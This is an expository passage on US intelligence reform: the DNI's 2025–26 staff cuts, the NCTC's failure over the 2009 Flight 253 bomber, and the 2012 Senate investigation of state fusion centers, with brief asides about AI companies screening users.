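The former commissioners had recommended a "relatively small staff" for the DNI, and by 2014 some of them worried that the office was becoming another layer of bureaucracy. In August 2025, then-DNI Tulsi Gabbard announced much larger cuts than they had suggested. She planned to reduce the office's staff by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. She also planned to close or shrink several units and move some of their work elsewhere, including that of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center.

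A DNI can order many staff cuts alone, but only Congress can abolish a center or a duty that it wrote into law. Congress last amended the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 on December 18, 2025. The office does not regularly publish its staff size, so outsiders cannot easily tell how close Gabbard came to her target. Staff cuts alone would not reduce the DNI's legal powers, but they would leave the DNI less able to check what the agencies say about their budgets and to follow up on common standards, the tasks on which the office had its clearest successes.

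Jay Clayton became the ninth DNI on August 3, 2026. He had been a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, according to the Financial Express. He had advised the intelligence community but had never run any part of it. Two months later, President Trump also put him in charge of a new White House task force on AI.

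## The National Counterterrorism Center and the Christmas Day bomber

The NCTC, part of the DNI's office, is the reform that most directly responds to the Hazmi and Mihdhar case. Its analysts can read terrorism reports that agencies used to withhold from one another. In December 2009, those analysts and their CIA counterparts had access to nearly everything the government knew about a man who was about to carry a bomb onto an airliner, but they did not connect the information. This failure is probably the best public evidence of what wider access achieves by itself.

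### How the center came about

In 2003, before the 9/11 Commission reported, the Bush administration opened the Terrorist Threat Integration Center at CIA headquarters to pool terrorism analysis. Its staff came from many agencies, and its head reported to the Director of Central Intelligence. The commission saw two weaknesses in the center. It had no authority over operations, so its analysts could not make sure that anyone acted on the threats they described. It also competed with other units at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI for a small number of experienced specialists.

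President George W. Bush replaced the Terrorist Threat Integration Center with the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) by executive order in August 2004, and Congress wrote the new center into the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December. The act gave the center two main jobs. It is the government's primary organization for analyzing intelligence on terrorism, except for intelligence that concerns only domestic terrorists. It also does "strategic operational planning", which means working out what each department's diplomats, soldiers, police or intelligence officers should do about terrorism, and assigning the tasks. The departments carry out the tasks, and the center may not direct that work. The center's director reports to the director of national intelligence on analysis and to the president on planning.

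The commissioners had also wanted the director to have a say in who ran counterterrorism at the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department, because they feared an office with "great nominal authority and little real power". Congress left that out. The planners could assign the FBI a task but could only complain if the FBI neglected it.

### Loaned analysts, many networks and one list of names

Many of the center's analysts are on loan from other agencies. An officer from the NSA knows what the NSA collects and whom to ask for it, and can explain its reports to colleagues who have never worked there. One weakness is that the home agency still controls the officer's career and can recall the officer.

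The center also has unusually wide access to data. Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, in views attached to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010), described it as the only intelligence agency that had access to all intelligence databases as well as law enforcement information. But in 2009 the databases were still separate, and some analysts looking for everything on one person had to search several in turn.

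The center's own main database is the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), a classified store of records on known and suspected international terrorists. It grew out of the State Department's TIPOFF list. A TIDE record does not by itself stop anyone from traveling. For that, a name has to go through several more steps:

1. An agency nominates a person, and the center's staff create or update a TIDE record.
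2. If the record contains enough "derogatory" information, meaning evidence of a link to terrorism, the center sends the name to the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI leads.
3. The Screening Center decides whether to add the name to the Terrorist Screening Database, the government's master watchlist.
4. It then sends parts of the watchlist to the organizations that check people at consulates, borders and airports. Travelers on the Selectee list get extra screening before a flight, and those on the No Fly list may not board.

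The watchlist consists mostly of names, birth dates and other identifiers, without the intelligence behind them. A border officer can therefore learn that a traveler is a suspect without learning which source identified him. This is close to the Commission's idea of separating facts from sources. It works better for names than for most other intelligence, because a name seldom reveals how the government obtained it.

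### What the government knew about Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam as it descended into Detroit. The bomb caught fire instead of exploding, injuring him and two other passengers, and the crew restrained him. Al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the group's branch in Yemen, had organized the plot.

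According to the White House's summary of its review (2010), several agencies had collected relevant information, most of it since mid-October. The plainest warning came from Abdulmutallab's father, who told officers at the American embassy in Abuja on November 18 that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and was planning to go to Yemen. The State Department sent a cable nominating the son for the watchlist, and embassy officials recommended putting him on the No Fly list. The CIA also had reports relating to him but did not send out some of the key ones until after the attack.

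The NSA held information that partly identified Abdulmutallab. Newspapers reported soon after the attempted bombing that the agency had intercepted al Qaeda members in Yemen discussing an attack by a Nigerian. The White House and the Senate committee did not publicly confirm that detail, but the White House acknowledged earlier fragments of information about a man later thought to be Abdulmutallab and his part in AQAP's attack planning. The NSA's policy was not to nominate anyone for TIDE, the system the center used to track suspects, on the basis of a partial identification, so this information was never entered there.

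The State Department's files showed that Abdulmutallab had a valid American visa, but officials at first thought he had none because his name was misspelled. The Senate committee believed that a consular officer would probably have found the visa by searching for his passport number or by using software that tolerates spelling errors.

Officials at CIA headquarters and in the center's watchlisting office decided that the father's warning justified a TIDE record but not a place on any watchlist. The watchlisting staff normally processed the nominations they received without looking for more evidence. Other databases held reports that might have qualified Abdulmutallab for the watchlist, but nobody was responsible for searching them for a man whose record still contained so little. His name therefore stayed in TIDE, which airlines could not see.

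### Was it a failure of sharing?

President Obama asked John Brennan, his adviser on counterterrorism, to lead the review. Brennan's team found that analysts had failed to combine the intelligence they had, that no one had taken responsibility for following up the threat, and that the watchlisting system had shortcomings. The team wrote that all the relevant information was available before the attack to the analysts at the CIA and the NCTC whose job was to combine different kinds of intelligence, and it explicitly rejected the explanation from 2001. Dennis Blair, the DNI, told Congress that the problem was "a failure to connect, integrate, and understand the intelligence we had".

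Brennan was not a neutral judge of the NCTC, because he had helped to build it. He had run the Threat Integration Center and was the NCTC's first, interim head. He concluded that the NCTC needed no reorganization, but he took some of the blame himself. In remarks that American Rhetoric published, he said he had told the president that he "let him down".

The Senate Intelligence Committee had less reason to protect the center. It unanimously approved a classified report in March 2010 and released a summary in May that listed fourteen "points of failure". The table groups them by what went wrong and uses the committee's numbers.

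| What went wrong | Points of failure |
|---|---|
| Screening did not stop him | The State Department did not revoke his visa (1); he was not on the watchlist, the Selectee list or the No Fly list (2) |
| People could not see reports | The CIA did not send reports to all its own offices that needed them (3) and held back key reporting until after the attack (5); an FBI analyst could not open relevant reports (8) |
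| People did not search far enough | A CIA regional division did not search other databases (4); a CIA counterterrorism office made only a limited search for his name (6); the NCTC's watchlisting office did no further research (10) |
| People did not connect reports | CIA counterterrorism analysts (7) and NCTC analysts (9) missed the links; other analysts neither connected reports that partly identified him nor made sure that everyone relevant received them (12) |
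| The NSA did not follow up | It did not pursue possible ways of collecting more (11) or nominate him for TIDE or the watchlist (13) |
| Analysts had other priorities | They concentrated on AQAP's threat to Americans in Yemen and paid too little attention to the United States itself (14) |

Some press reports presented this as a rejection of the White House's account. CBS News' *Failures in Christmas Attack Mirror 9/11* said the committee disagreed with the administration and saw some of the same systemic problems as in 2001. The committee's leaders, Feinstein and Bond, had earlier said CIA material and intercepts "never reached the proper places".

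The two accounts conflict less than that suggests. Three of the fourteen points, and part of a fourth, concern reports that did not reach people who could have used them. Some of the causes were trivial. The FBI analyst could not open reports in the Bureau's own systems because someone had set up her computer profile incorrectly. The committee thought that intelligence officers elsewhere who followed Yemen might have made the connection if the CIA had distributed its reporting. But even Chambliss and Burr, who disputed Blair's description, wrote that the CIA and the NCTC each had access to all the relevant reporting on Abdulmutallab. Poor sharing kept other people from noticing the plot, but it does not explain why the two agencies with the main responsibility missed it.

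The White House and the committee disagreed about the visa. Brennan's team thought the State Department would have revoked it only if intelligence analysts had first connected the reports and put Abdulmutallab on the watchlist. The committee argued that the department had its own duty to judge who might enter the country, and that the embassy's suspicions about extremists in Yemen were enough reason to revoke the visa. The committee had the better argument, because its remedy required only that one official act on one credible warning, without any fusion of intelligence. Revocation might still not have kept him off the plane, because there was apparently no system for telling all airlines electronically about revoked visas, and the committee had to recommend one.

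### Why access was not enough

Analysts at the NCTC, the CIA and the NSA were worried mainly about imminent AQAP attacks in Yemen, though they had also written that the group posed a growing threat to the United States and had described some of the bombing methods it might use. The intelligence community's leaders did not assign more analysts to the problem, although the 2004 act had given the DNI some power to move people and money to do so. The White House found that general warnings about AQAP had not led to an aggressive search for the specific people it might send.

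It was also unclear who was responsible for that search. The White House said the CIA and the NCTC overlapped intentionally, so that one could catch what the other missed. The NCTC told the Senate committee that no single agency had sole responsibility for "connecting dots", and that terrorism analysts should work as a team without fixed areas of responsibility. Its daily report, "Threats and Threads", covered only the most serious threats, and no office at the center examined all the others. Chambliss and Burr pointed out that a low-priority threat looks serious once it succeeds. They valued the overlap but said that one agency still had to be accountable for the result.

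Richard Posner's defense of rival agencies works only if each agency does the whole search independently. At Christmas 2009 the two agencies had the same priorities and similar tools, and neither thought it was responsible for the whole search, so having two added little protection. The 9/11 Commission had proposed that the center manage individual cases from start to finish. By 2009 the center wrote assessments for senior officials and assigned broad tasks to departments, but nobody there managed any case that way.

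Better tools might have helped. The center's officials told Senate staff that the center lacked the technical means to follow every lead and relied on analysts' memories to link reports. Analysts in the case said they struggled to search a huge volume of intelligence while keeping up with their daily work. The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, since the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands and officials had considered other threats more urgent.

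A calculation with invented numbers shows why volume matters. Suppose a database holds records on 500,000 people, 5 of whom are plotting attacks. A screening method flags 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 5 plotters (0.99 × 5 = 4.95) and about 5,000 innocent people (0.01 × 499,995). Only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct, even though the method classifies 99 percent of people correctly. If each flag takes an analyst a working day to check, checking them all will take one person about 20 years.

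If a second clue has the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will again flag nearly all the plotters but only about 50 of the 5,000 innocent people. About one flag in 11 will then be right. This is the mathematical argument for fusion, and it explains how reports that mean little separately can identify someone when an analyst combines them. But two reports that both come from one father's fears count as roughly one clue. Someone also has to run the second check on everyone the first one flagged, and in 2009 the center's watchlisting staff did not do this.

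Real clues also vary in strength. Very few fathers go to a foreign embassy to report their own sons, so the warning from Abuja was much stronger evidence than a name that resembled one in an intercept. The committee found that watchlisting staff did not believe the rules allowed them to give such a report extra weight.

An AI company that screens its users for attempts to build a weapon also has to find a few real plotters among many records, and it probably has far more records and an even smaller share of plotters.

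### The fixes of 2010

In the *Presidential Memorandum Regarding 12/25/2009 Attempted Terrorist Attack*, Obama ordered changes at most of the agencies involved. He told the NCTC to set up a process for pursuing threats "thoroughly and exhaustively", which included working out what other agencies should do about each one. He also told it to create a unit to look for more information to add to TIDE records. Nobody had performed either task for Abdulmutallab. The center responded to the first order by forming teams of analysts, known as the Pursuit Group, to follow leads that were too small or vague for its daily threat reports.

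Obama told the DNI to clarify which analysts were responsible for what and to speed up work on tools that search several databases at once. The CIA had to issue guidance on sending reports out on time; the Senate committee wanted a two-day limit for urgent subjects. The Terrorist Screening Center had to check its lists for visa holders, beginning with the No Fly list, and recommend whether to change the watchlisting criteria.

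The outside panel that Blair appointed, led by former CIA deputy director John McLaughlin, endorsed three of the committee's classified recommendations but opposed one that would have widened access to certain counterterrorism information. The committee stood by its proposal. Even after the Christmas Day failure, experienced officials disagreed about whether more people should see the most sensitive reports.

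New watchlisting guidance took effect later in 2010, and officials said that a single tip from a credible source could now be enough to put someone on the watchlist. According to Gorton and colleagues, the No Fly list grew from 12 names in September 2001 to more than 20,000 by September 2013. A looser standard would probably have caught Abdulmutallab, but it also leads to more mistakes, which can be hard for the people affected to correct. Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, spent years in court before she learned that she had been placed on the No Fly list because an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly in 2004.

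No public study has measured whether the new teams found plots that the old system would have missed. The known cases are mixed. In May 2010 Faisal Shahzad, an American citizen trained by the Pakistani Taliban, left a car bomb in Times Square that failed to explode. No agency had identified him as a threat. Officials added him to the No Fly list two days after the attempt, but the airline had not checked the latest version and let him board a flight to Dubai. Border officers found his name on the passenger list and removed him before takeoff.

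In October 2010, officials found two AQAP bombs hidden in printers on cargo planes, mainly because Saudi intelligence had told them which packages to look for. This was a clear success for intelligence sharing between governments. But nobody had to piece together scattered clues, so the case offers little evidence about whether analysts had become better at that.

The case of Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the Boston Marathon bombers, was a closer test of the new system. The CIA had him entered in TIDE in late 2011, after a second Russian warning. The entry had the wrong birth dates and a different spelling of his name, so the watchlist did not produce a match when he flew to Russia in January 2012. The agencies had shared the information this time, but these errors made it almost useless at the airport.

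### Has the center worked?

Defenders of the system usually point out that the United States has not suffered another attack like September 11. Gorton and colleagues made this argument in 2014, and there had still been no such attack twelve years later. WXXI News' *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) reported a broad view that the country is safer at home. Steven Cash, a former CIA and Homeland Security official, said the agencies had made important advances in information sharing but called the process imperfect.

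The absence of another attack on the scale of September 11 is weak evidence that the center is effective. The country had suffered no attack of that size before 2001 either, so a quarter of a century without one might not have been very surprising even without the NCTC. Over the same period, American forces killed many of al Qaeda's leaders, airlines reinforced their cockpit doors, and governments made it harder for suspects to travel. It is hard to separate the center's contribution from the effects of these measures. The attack on Flight 253 failed because the bomb was faulty. Gorton and colleagues called the lack of another major attack a success but warned that a quiet period can end suddenly.

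A stronger case would cite specific plots that the center's analysts uncovered and others would have missed. Officials say there have been many. The White House wrote in 2010 that Americans would never hear about a number of them. Brennan claimed that the government had performed superbly in every other case of the previous year, but that was too generous. Seven weeks before the Detroit flight, an Army psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas, after FBI task forces had seen some of his emails to Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher linked to AQAP.

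Officials have good reason to keep successes secret, because describing a foiled plot can expose the source that revealed it. They also have an incentive to claim credit that outsiders cannot check. The public record covers failures far more than successes, so it probably makes the center look worse than it is. It is reasonable to believe that pooling intelligence has helped, because analysts can now find answers in other agencies' files, which their predecessors in 2000 could not query. People outside the government do not know how many attacks, if any, this has prevented.

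### The center in late 2026

Three people led the center between January 2025 and November 2026, and the Senate confirmed only one of them, Joe Kent. Don Holstead, an FBI veteran, was acting director from January 2025, according to ODNI's *Director NCTC*. Kent succeeded him that July and resigned on March 17, 2026, saying that he could not support the war with Iran, according to Kim's *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat* (2026). His deputy, Joseph Weirsky, a 26-year Marine Corps veteran, then became acting director. President Trump sent Weirsky's nomination for the permanent post to the Senate on November 10, and the Intelligence Committee scheduled a hearing for November 18, according to Legis1's *Counterterrorism Chief Nominee To Be Vetted In Senate Hearing* (2026).

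ODNI's *National Counterterrorism Center* still describes the center's mission in terms of the two jobs Congress assigned it in 2004, integrating intelligence on terrorism and planning for the whole government. But the center's work expanded to include members of several Latin American drug cartels and gangs when the State Department designated those groups as foreign terrorist organizations in February 2025.

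The center's staff numbers are not public, but the DNI's office as a whole shrank sharply in 2026, and the cuts fell partly on staff loaned by other agencies, on whom the center depends. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the office was believed to have sent loaned personnel back to their home agencies. *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026), citing NBC News, reported that by November the new DNI, Jay Clayton, was asking some of them to return. If any came from the NCTC, the center also lost their knowledge of earlier reports, and its officials had told the Senate in 2010 that they relied on individual analysts' memories to link one report with another.

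## State fusion centers and the 2012 Senate investigation

On April 1, 2001, a state trooper in Oklahoma stopped Nawaf al-Hazmi for speeding, wrote him a ticket and let him go. The CIA had known for a year that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but his name was not on any list a trooper could check.

Local police meet far more people than the FBI does, so it helps if they know whom federal agencies are looking for. They also notice things federal agencies might want to know about, such as a theft of explosives. State fusion centers are meant to pass information in both directions. In 2012, Senate investigators examined what the centers had sent to federal intelligence agencies and found almost nothing useful against terrorism.

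### How the centers began

State and local agencies started the first fusion centers without a federal law establishing them. In 1996 the Los Angeles County sheriff's department started a Terrorism Early Warning Group, in which deputies compared reports with city police, firefighters, health officials and the FBI. Georgia opened a center in October 2001, and many other states followed over the next few years. Governors and police chiefs would have to respond first to an attack, and they complained that federal agencies told them too little. When GAO, the congressional auditor, contacted 58 centers in 2007, officials at 43 said their centers were operating.

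The federal government later supported the centers with money and guidance. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Advancing the Homeland Security Information Sharing Environment* (2017), states have been able to spend federal homeland security grants on the centers since 2005. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Justice Department published 18 guiding principles for the centers in 2006.

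The Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007 defined a fusion center as a joint effort by two or more federal, state, local or tribal agencies that combine resources, expertise or information to deal with "criminal or terrorist activity". The act also directed DHS to send intelligence officers to the centers, train their staff and help them use federal information.

The word "criminal" gave the centers a much wider job than the one that had concerned the 9/11 Commission. Most states see very little terrorism and a great deal of drug trafficking, and a state legislature that pays for analysts will want help with the crime it has. The Congressional Research Service, in *Fusion Centers: Issues and Options for Congress* (2007), found that fewer than 15 percent of the centers it interviewed worked only on terrorism. The centers also leave terrorism investigations to joint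 terrorism task forces, which are led by the FBI and include local officers. Police Chief Magazine's *Fusion Centers* stresses that these investigations belong to the task forces by law.

### Who owns and pays for them

Fusion centers belong to the states and cities that run them, and almost all are housed in law enforcement agencies. State and local governments employ most of the analysts. DHS cannot give orders to a center's director, but it provides training, security clearances and connections to federal networks. It also lends some officers from its Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A), the main federal link to the centers.

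DHS estimated that the network cost about $322 million in 2016. States paid about 35 percent and local governments 25 percent. Federal grants, mostly from DHS, covered 22 percent, and direct federal spending, such as salaries for federal staff at the centers, made up 16 percent.

An agency in each state receives the federal grants and divides them among many homeland security projects, so DHS does not decide how much each fusion center gets. Federal rules required the state to put some of the money into its fusion center but set no minimum, and the House Homeland Security Committee staff pointed out that one dollar would have met the requirement. In 34 of 56 states and territories, the agency dividing the money was part of the emergency management department, whose priorities could differ from those of the police. The committee's staff thought a center's share often depended on how well the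 people involved got along.

Grants were nevertheless DHS's best means of influence, because it could attach conditions to them. It used those conditions to make centers adopt privacy protections and answer questions from the Terrorist Screening Center. This influence shrank as funding fell by 52 percent for the main state grant program and 30 percent for the large-city program between 2008 and 2017. One center lost three-quarters of its staff when its city stopped receiving the large-city grant.

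### From a local tip to a federal reader

At the time of the Senate investigation, most of what the centers sent to federal intelligence agencies traveled in Homeland Intelligence Reports. These were raw reports: they passed on what someone had seen or said, without much analysis. DHS officers wrote them, using information from their state and local colleagues. A typical report went through these steps:

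1. A police officer or analyst told the DHS officer at the center about an arrest, a traffic stop or something that looked suspicious.
2. The DHS officer decided whether federal agencies would want to know and drafted a report.
3. The draft went to I&A's Reporting Branch in Washington, which checked whether it was useful and met the department's standards.
4. From 2009, DHS lawyers and the department's privacy and civil rights officials reviewed it as well.
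5. DHS either published the report to its own staff and the intelligence agencies or canceled it.

The officers who wrote these reports had an unusually sensitive job because they recorded information about Americans for intelligence agencies. DHS required only a week of training before sending them out. They answered to I&A's State and Local Program Office, while their drafts went to the Reporting Branch, which saw the bad ones but had no authority over the officers who wrote them. Supervisors did not judge the officers on the quality of their reports, and officers who repeatedly wrote useless or possibly illegal ones were not reprimanded.

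The 9/11 Commission had complained that officials were penalized for sharing too much information. DHS removed that penalty at the fusion centers but gave officers no reason to be selective, so they produced a stream of reports that federal readers had little reason to open. A former head of the Reporting Branch said he had sometimes been proud of his unit's work and had sometimes thought, "what a bunch of crap is coming through."

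### What the Senate investigators found

His remark comes from *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* (2012), by the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Carl Levin, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Tom Coburn, its senior Republican, had started the investigation. Over two years, staff from both parties interviewed more than 50 people, surveyed the centers, reviewed grant records and studied spending at five centers in detail.

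The Senate investigators read every raw DHS report based on fusion center information from April 1, 2009, to April 30, 2010, including drafts that DHS never published. This complete review was the most valuable part of their work, because evidence about intelligence usually consists of examples chosen by the agencies themselves.

DHS officers drafted 610 reports in those thirteen months. The department never published 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The investigators counted 94 with some connection to terrorism among the 386 unclassified reports it published. Most of the others described ordinary crime, largely arrests for smuggling drugs, cash or people.

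Even the 94 reports were often weak. Some repeated old press releases or news stories. Others gave the National Counterterrorism Center information about encounters with people on the watchlist that it had already received through a faster FBI channel. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot.

Reports were also late, typically by months and sometimes by nearly a year. At times hundreds of drafts were waiting for a decision, although only about 47 arrived per month on average. If 200 were waiting and DHS handled them only as fast as new ones came in, each new draft would wait more than four months. A delay that long defeats the purpose of a warning, however good the original tip was.

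The investigators also looked at cases that DHS had presented as successes. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) mentions one of them, a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The FBI began following the plotter, Colorado resident Najibullah Zazi, because of an email he had sent to an al Qaeda contact in Pakistan. Colorado's fusion center then contributed analysts to the investigation, which was useful, but it had not detected the plot.

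DHS knew more about these weaknesses than it had admitted. An assessment it requested in 2010 found widespread gaps in the centers' basic ability to share information on terrorism. When the subcommittee asked for the assessment, DHS first denied that it existed, then disputed whether Congress could have it, and finally handed it over. Meanwhile, senior officials publicly described the centers as one of the centerpieces of the country's counterterrorism strategy.

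### Money that DHS could not trace

DHS could not say how much it had spent on fusion centers. Its estimates for 2003 to 2011 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion, mainly because the money reached the centers through general grants that each state divided up itself.

The five spending studies showed where some of the money went. The San Diego center bought 55 flat-screen televisions for about $75,000. Officials there said they used the televisions partly for "open-source monitoring" and, when investigators asked, explained that this meant watching the news. Arizona bought a sport utility vehicle and gave it to the Flagstaff fire department, and Cleveland officials bought laptops for the county medical examiner. Money also went to hidden cameras and other surveillance equipment, though a center that analyzes information has little use for them.

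DHS told the subcommittee that its rules allowed all these purchases. Some may have made sense for a fire department or a medical examiner. But all five centers lacked basic capabilities that DHS considered essential, and nobody at DHS was checking whether the grants filled those gaps.

Two of the centers on DHS's list did not exist. Wyoming officials told the investigators that they had no fusion center, and Philadelphia's had not yet opened, although it had been receiving federal money for years. DHS could have found this out with a phone call or a visit, but it had little incentive to check because it cited the number of centers it recognized as a sign of progress.

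### The privacy review

The best-known parts of the Senate report concern drafts that DHS stopped. Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* lists one on a Muslim group's book recommendations and others on American citizens speaking at mosques or talking to Muslim groups about parenting. Another draft described a motorcycle club's leaflets advising members to be polite to the police. One was about two men in a fishing boat near the Mexican border who had avoided eye contact. Its reviewer thought that fishing where few others did might be slightly odd, but was nowhere near enough for an intelligence report.

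Drafts like these also raise a legal problem. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions such as authorized law enforcement work. The law protects activities like attending a lecture or recommending a book. The ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark with Statement on DHS* gives another example of how loosely some people at the department thought about these limits. A former DHS official told the investigators that the department wanted firefighters as intelligence sources because they can enter a home without a warrant.

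DHS introduced its additional review in 2009, the same year that a leaked I&A assessment of right-wing extremism caused a political uproar. The review stopped most of the troubling drafts from leaving the department, which protected people from wide circulation of the reports. But DHS kept copies of the drafts in its files, possibly in violation of the Privacy Act.

The DHS review process also delayed reports that were legal. DHS set it up hastily and coordinated it poorly, and a draft about a drug seizure could wait behind one about a mosque. Several offices had to approve each report, and none was responsible for the total delay. Like officials guarding secrets, the reviewers had reason to be cautious, because a delay was much less likely to get them into trouble than a bad report.

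Unclear cases are hard to review, but DHS could have avoided much of the delay by sorting drafts when they arrived. A report that names no Americans and describes no protected speech needs less legal attention than one about a sermon. Better training would have helped more, because reviewers spent much of their time on drafts that a competent officer would not have written. AI companies that report suspicious users to a government will need a similar review, because some of what people type to a chatbot is very private.

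### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011 a water pump burned out at a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the computer logs and found that someone had logged in to the control system from a Russian internet address months earlier. The information reached Illinois's fusion center, the Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, which reported on November 10 that hackers in Russia had stolen passwords and used them to destroy the pump.

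If true, this would have been the first known case of foreign hackers physically damaging an American utility. I&A repeated the claim in its own intelligence report and in a briefing for the intelligence community. A security consultant who had seen the Illinois report then described it publicly, and it became national news.

DHS specialists in industrial control systems went to Illinois with the FBI and found no evidence of an attack. The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He was on holiday in Russia in June when the utility asked him to look at some data, and he logged in from there. His username was in the log next to the Russian IP address. Kim Zetter, who interviewed him for Wired, reported that nobody had called him before the fusion center sent out its warning.

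The pump had failed and someone had logged in from Russia, but the analysts assumed the two events were connected, even though they were five months apart and the login used a legitimate user's name. No one tested this connection as the report was passed upward. I&A's version probably made the story look stronger, because a reader who saw both reports could mistake them for separate sources when both relied on the same log.

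If Russian hackers had been destroying pumps, waiting for certainty would have been a mistake, because other utilities would have needed to know within hours. But the center could have sent out the two facts, said that it had not yet reached the owner of the account, and then called him. DHS's later response is harder to defend than the center's haste. Its officials told the Senate investigators that the report had done what it was supposed to do, which was to generate interest.

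The case is useful for AI because a sign of trouble in a developer's systems would also be a technical record with several possible explanations. An odd login, or a model that contacts an outside server, may be an attack, a fault or an employee working from abroad. People inside the company are best able to tell which it is, and an intelligence officer who cannot reach them will be guessing.

### The replies

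Security Magazine reported that DHS called the Senate report outdated and inaccurate. The department also said the investigators focused too much on the information the program produced and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials.

The complaint about dates is partly fair. The newest reports the investigators read were more than two years old when the subcommittee published its findings, and DHS had been trying to improve its process in the meantime. But the false alarm in Illinois came well after those reports, and DHS officials did not treat it as a failure.

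Leaders of the full Senate Homeland Security Committee, to which the subcommittee belongs, also objected. Its chairman, Joseph Lieberman, strongly disagreed with the central finding. In a statement, the committee credited the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases." The ACLU replied that DHS had been unable to name any case in which a fusion center had prevented an attack. Both claims could be true, because a center can help with many investigations that others start, as Colorado's did with Zazi, without ever being the reason an attack fails.

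In 2013 the majority staff of the House Homeland Security Committee published a separate review that was much more favorable to the centers. The staff considered them a necessary part of homeland security that needed better direction, and called the lack of a national strategy "a barrier to the National Network reaching its full potential." The committee's *Information Sharing and State and Local Fusion Centers*, a statement from the same period, supported a "robust two-way flow" of information. The centers' national association adopted a strategy in 2014.

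GAO examined the network again in November 2014. It found that DHS was now assessing the centers' capabilities and had begun to look at results, but still could not accurately account for the federal money going to them. The Senate investigation's finding about money has probably held up best of all its findings, since GAO, which had no stake in the dispute, reached much the same conclusion two years later.

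### Was it a fair measure?

Much of the disagreement is about what the centers were for. The Senate investigators acknowledged that they were judging only what the federal government got for its counterterrorism spending, and that the centers might be valuable in criminal investigations or disasters. This was reasonable, because DHS had defended the program to Congress as counterterrorism and the investigators took their standard from the law and the department's own strategies.

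Coburn's summary went further than the evidence. He told NPR that no fusion center had produced "one piece of actionable intelligence in nine years", at a cost of probably more than $1.4 billion (Johnson 2012). His staff had read only thirteen months of reports, and $1.4 billion was the top of DHS's range of estimates.

Thirteen months is also a short time to look for something rare. If the centers produced one report that stopped a plot every thirteen months on average, and such reports arrived at random, a thirteen-month period would still contain none about 37 percent of the time. With an average of two, it would contain none about 14 percent of the time. The lack of a single foiled plot is therefore weaker evidence against the centers than it seems. The poor quality of the other reports is much stronger evidence, because there were hundreds of them and the investigators could judge each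 one.

emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer the* (2012), a blog post on the investigation, noticed a difficulty with its one objective measure, the number of reports that the centers' DHS officers submitted. A low number could mean that a center was failing to notice terrorists or that there were few terrorists around to notice. A high number might only mean that officers were reporting fishing trips. Without some idea of how much there was to find, the count can't distinguish a bad center from a quiet state.

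The reports the investigators chose may also have excluded the most serious information. A police officer with an urgent tip about a terrorist would sensibly call the nearest FBI task force, and many centers have close ties to one. A tip that went straight to the FBI might never have become a Homeland Intelligence Report. This would partly defend the centers but not the reporting system, since it implies that federal agencies were paying for a slow channel that people avoided when they had important information.

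The investigation's largest omission was information going the other way, from the centers to state and local police. If a center helps a trooper recognize the next Hazmi, a count of reports to Washington will not show it. DHS was right to say so, but it had little evidence of its own. Its annual assessments mostly measured whether centers had the right plans, staff and procedures, which a center could have without telling a trooper anything useful. In 2015 the network as a whole reached the assessments' highest level, the "Mature Stage". DHS did not begin using measures of performance designed by a group of center directors until 2016.

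A better test would follow individual tips and record how long each took to reach a person who could act, what that person did and whether the information was true. Congressional staff found in 2017 that the centers themselves often could not do this. The FBI gave them too little feedback on the suspicious activity reports they sent, and the centers in turn gave too little to local officers, who need it to learn which tips are useful and get better at choosing them.

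The available evidence supports both the Senate investigators' findings about the reports and DHS's point that reports were only part of the centers' work. The value of the rest of that work is unproven. Most of the people who said it was high ran the centers, paid for them or received free help from them.

### The network since 2017

House committee staff visited ten centers for their 2017 review, met with five others and surveyed all 78, of which 68 replied. They saw real improvement, particularly in how the centers helped one another during emergencies. But access to information was still a problem sixteen years after the attacks, and centers wanted more security clearances and wider use of Guardian, the FBI's system for tracking threats.

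Fusion centers were also losing access to information held by companies. Twitter and Facebook had restricted the centers' use of some of their data. The committee's staff recommended that the companies provide more while protecting privacy, but the recommendation was not binding. A fusion center can pool what its member agencies hold, but it has no general power to compel a company to share data, and a company that shares voluntarily can stop.

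Pooling information also created a new place for it to leak from. In 2020 hackers broke into a contractor that served fusion centers and exposed hundreds of thousands of sensitive records from the FBI, DHS and other agencies, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Like the diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning copied, these records were exposed through an organization that had not produced most of them. The Brennan Center argued that the fusion centers' problems were structural and proposed using federal funding and oversight to correct them.

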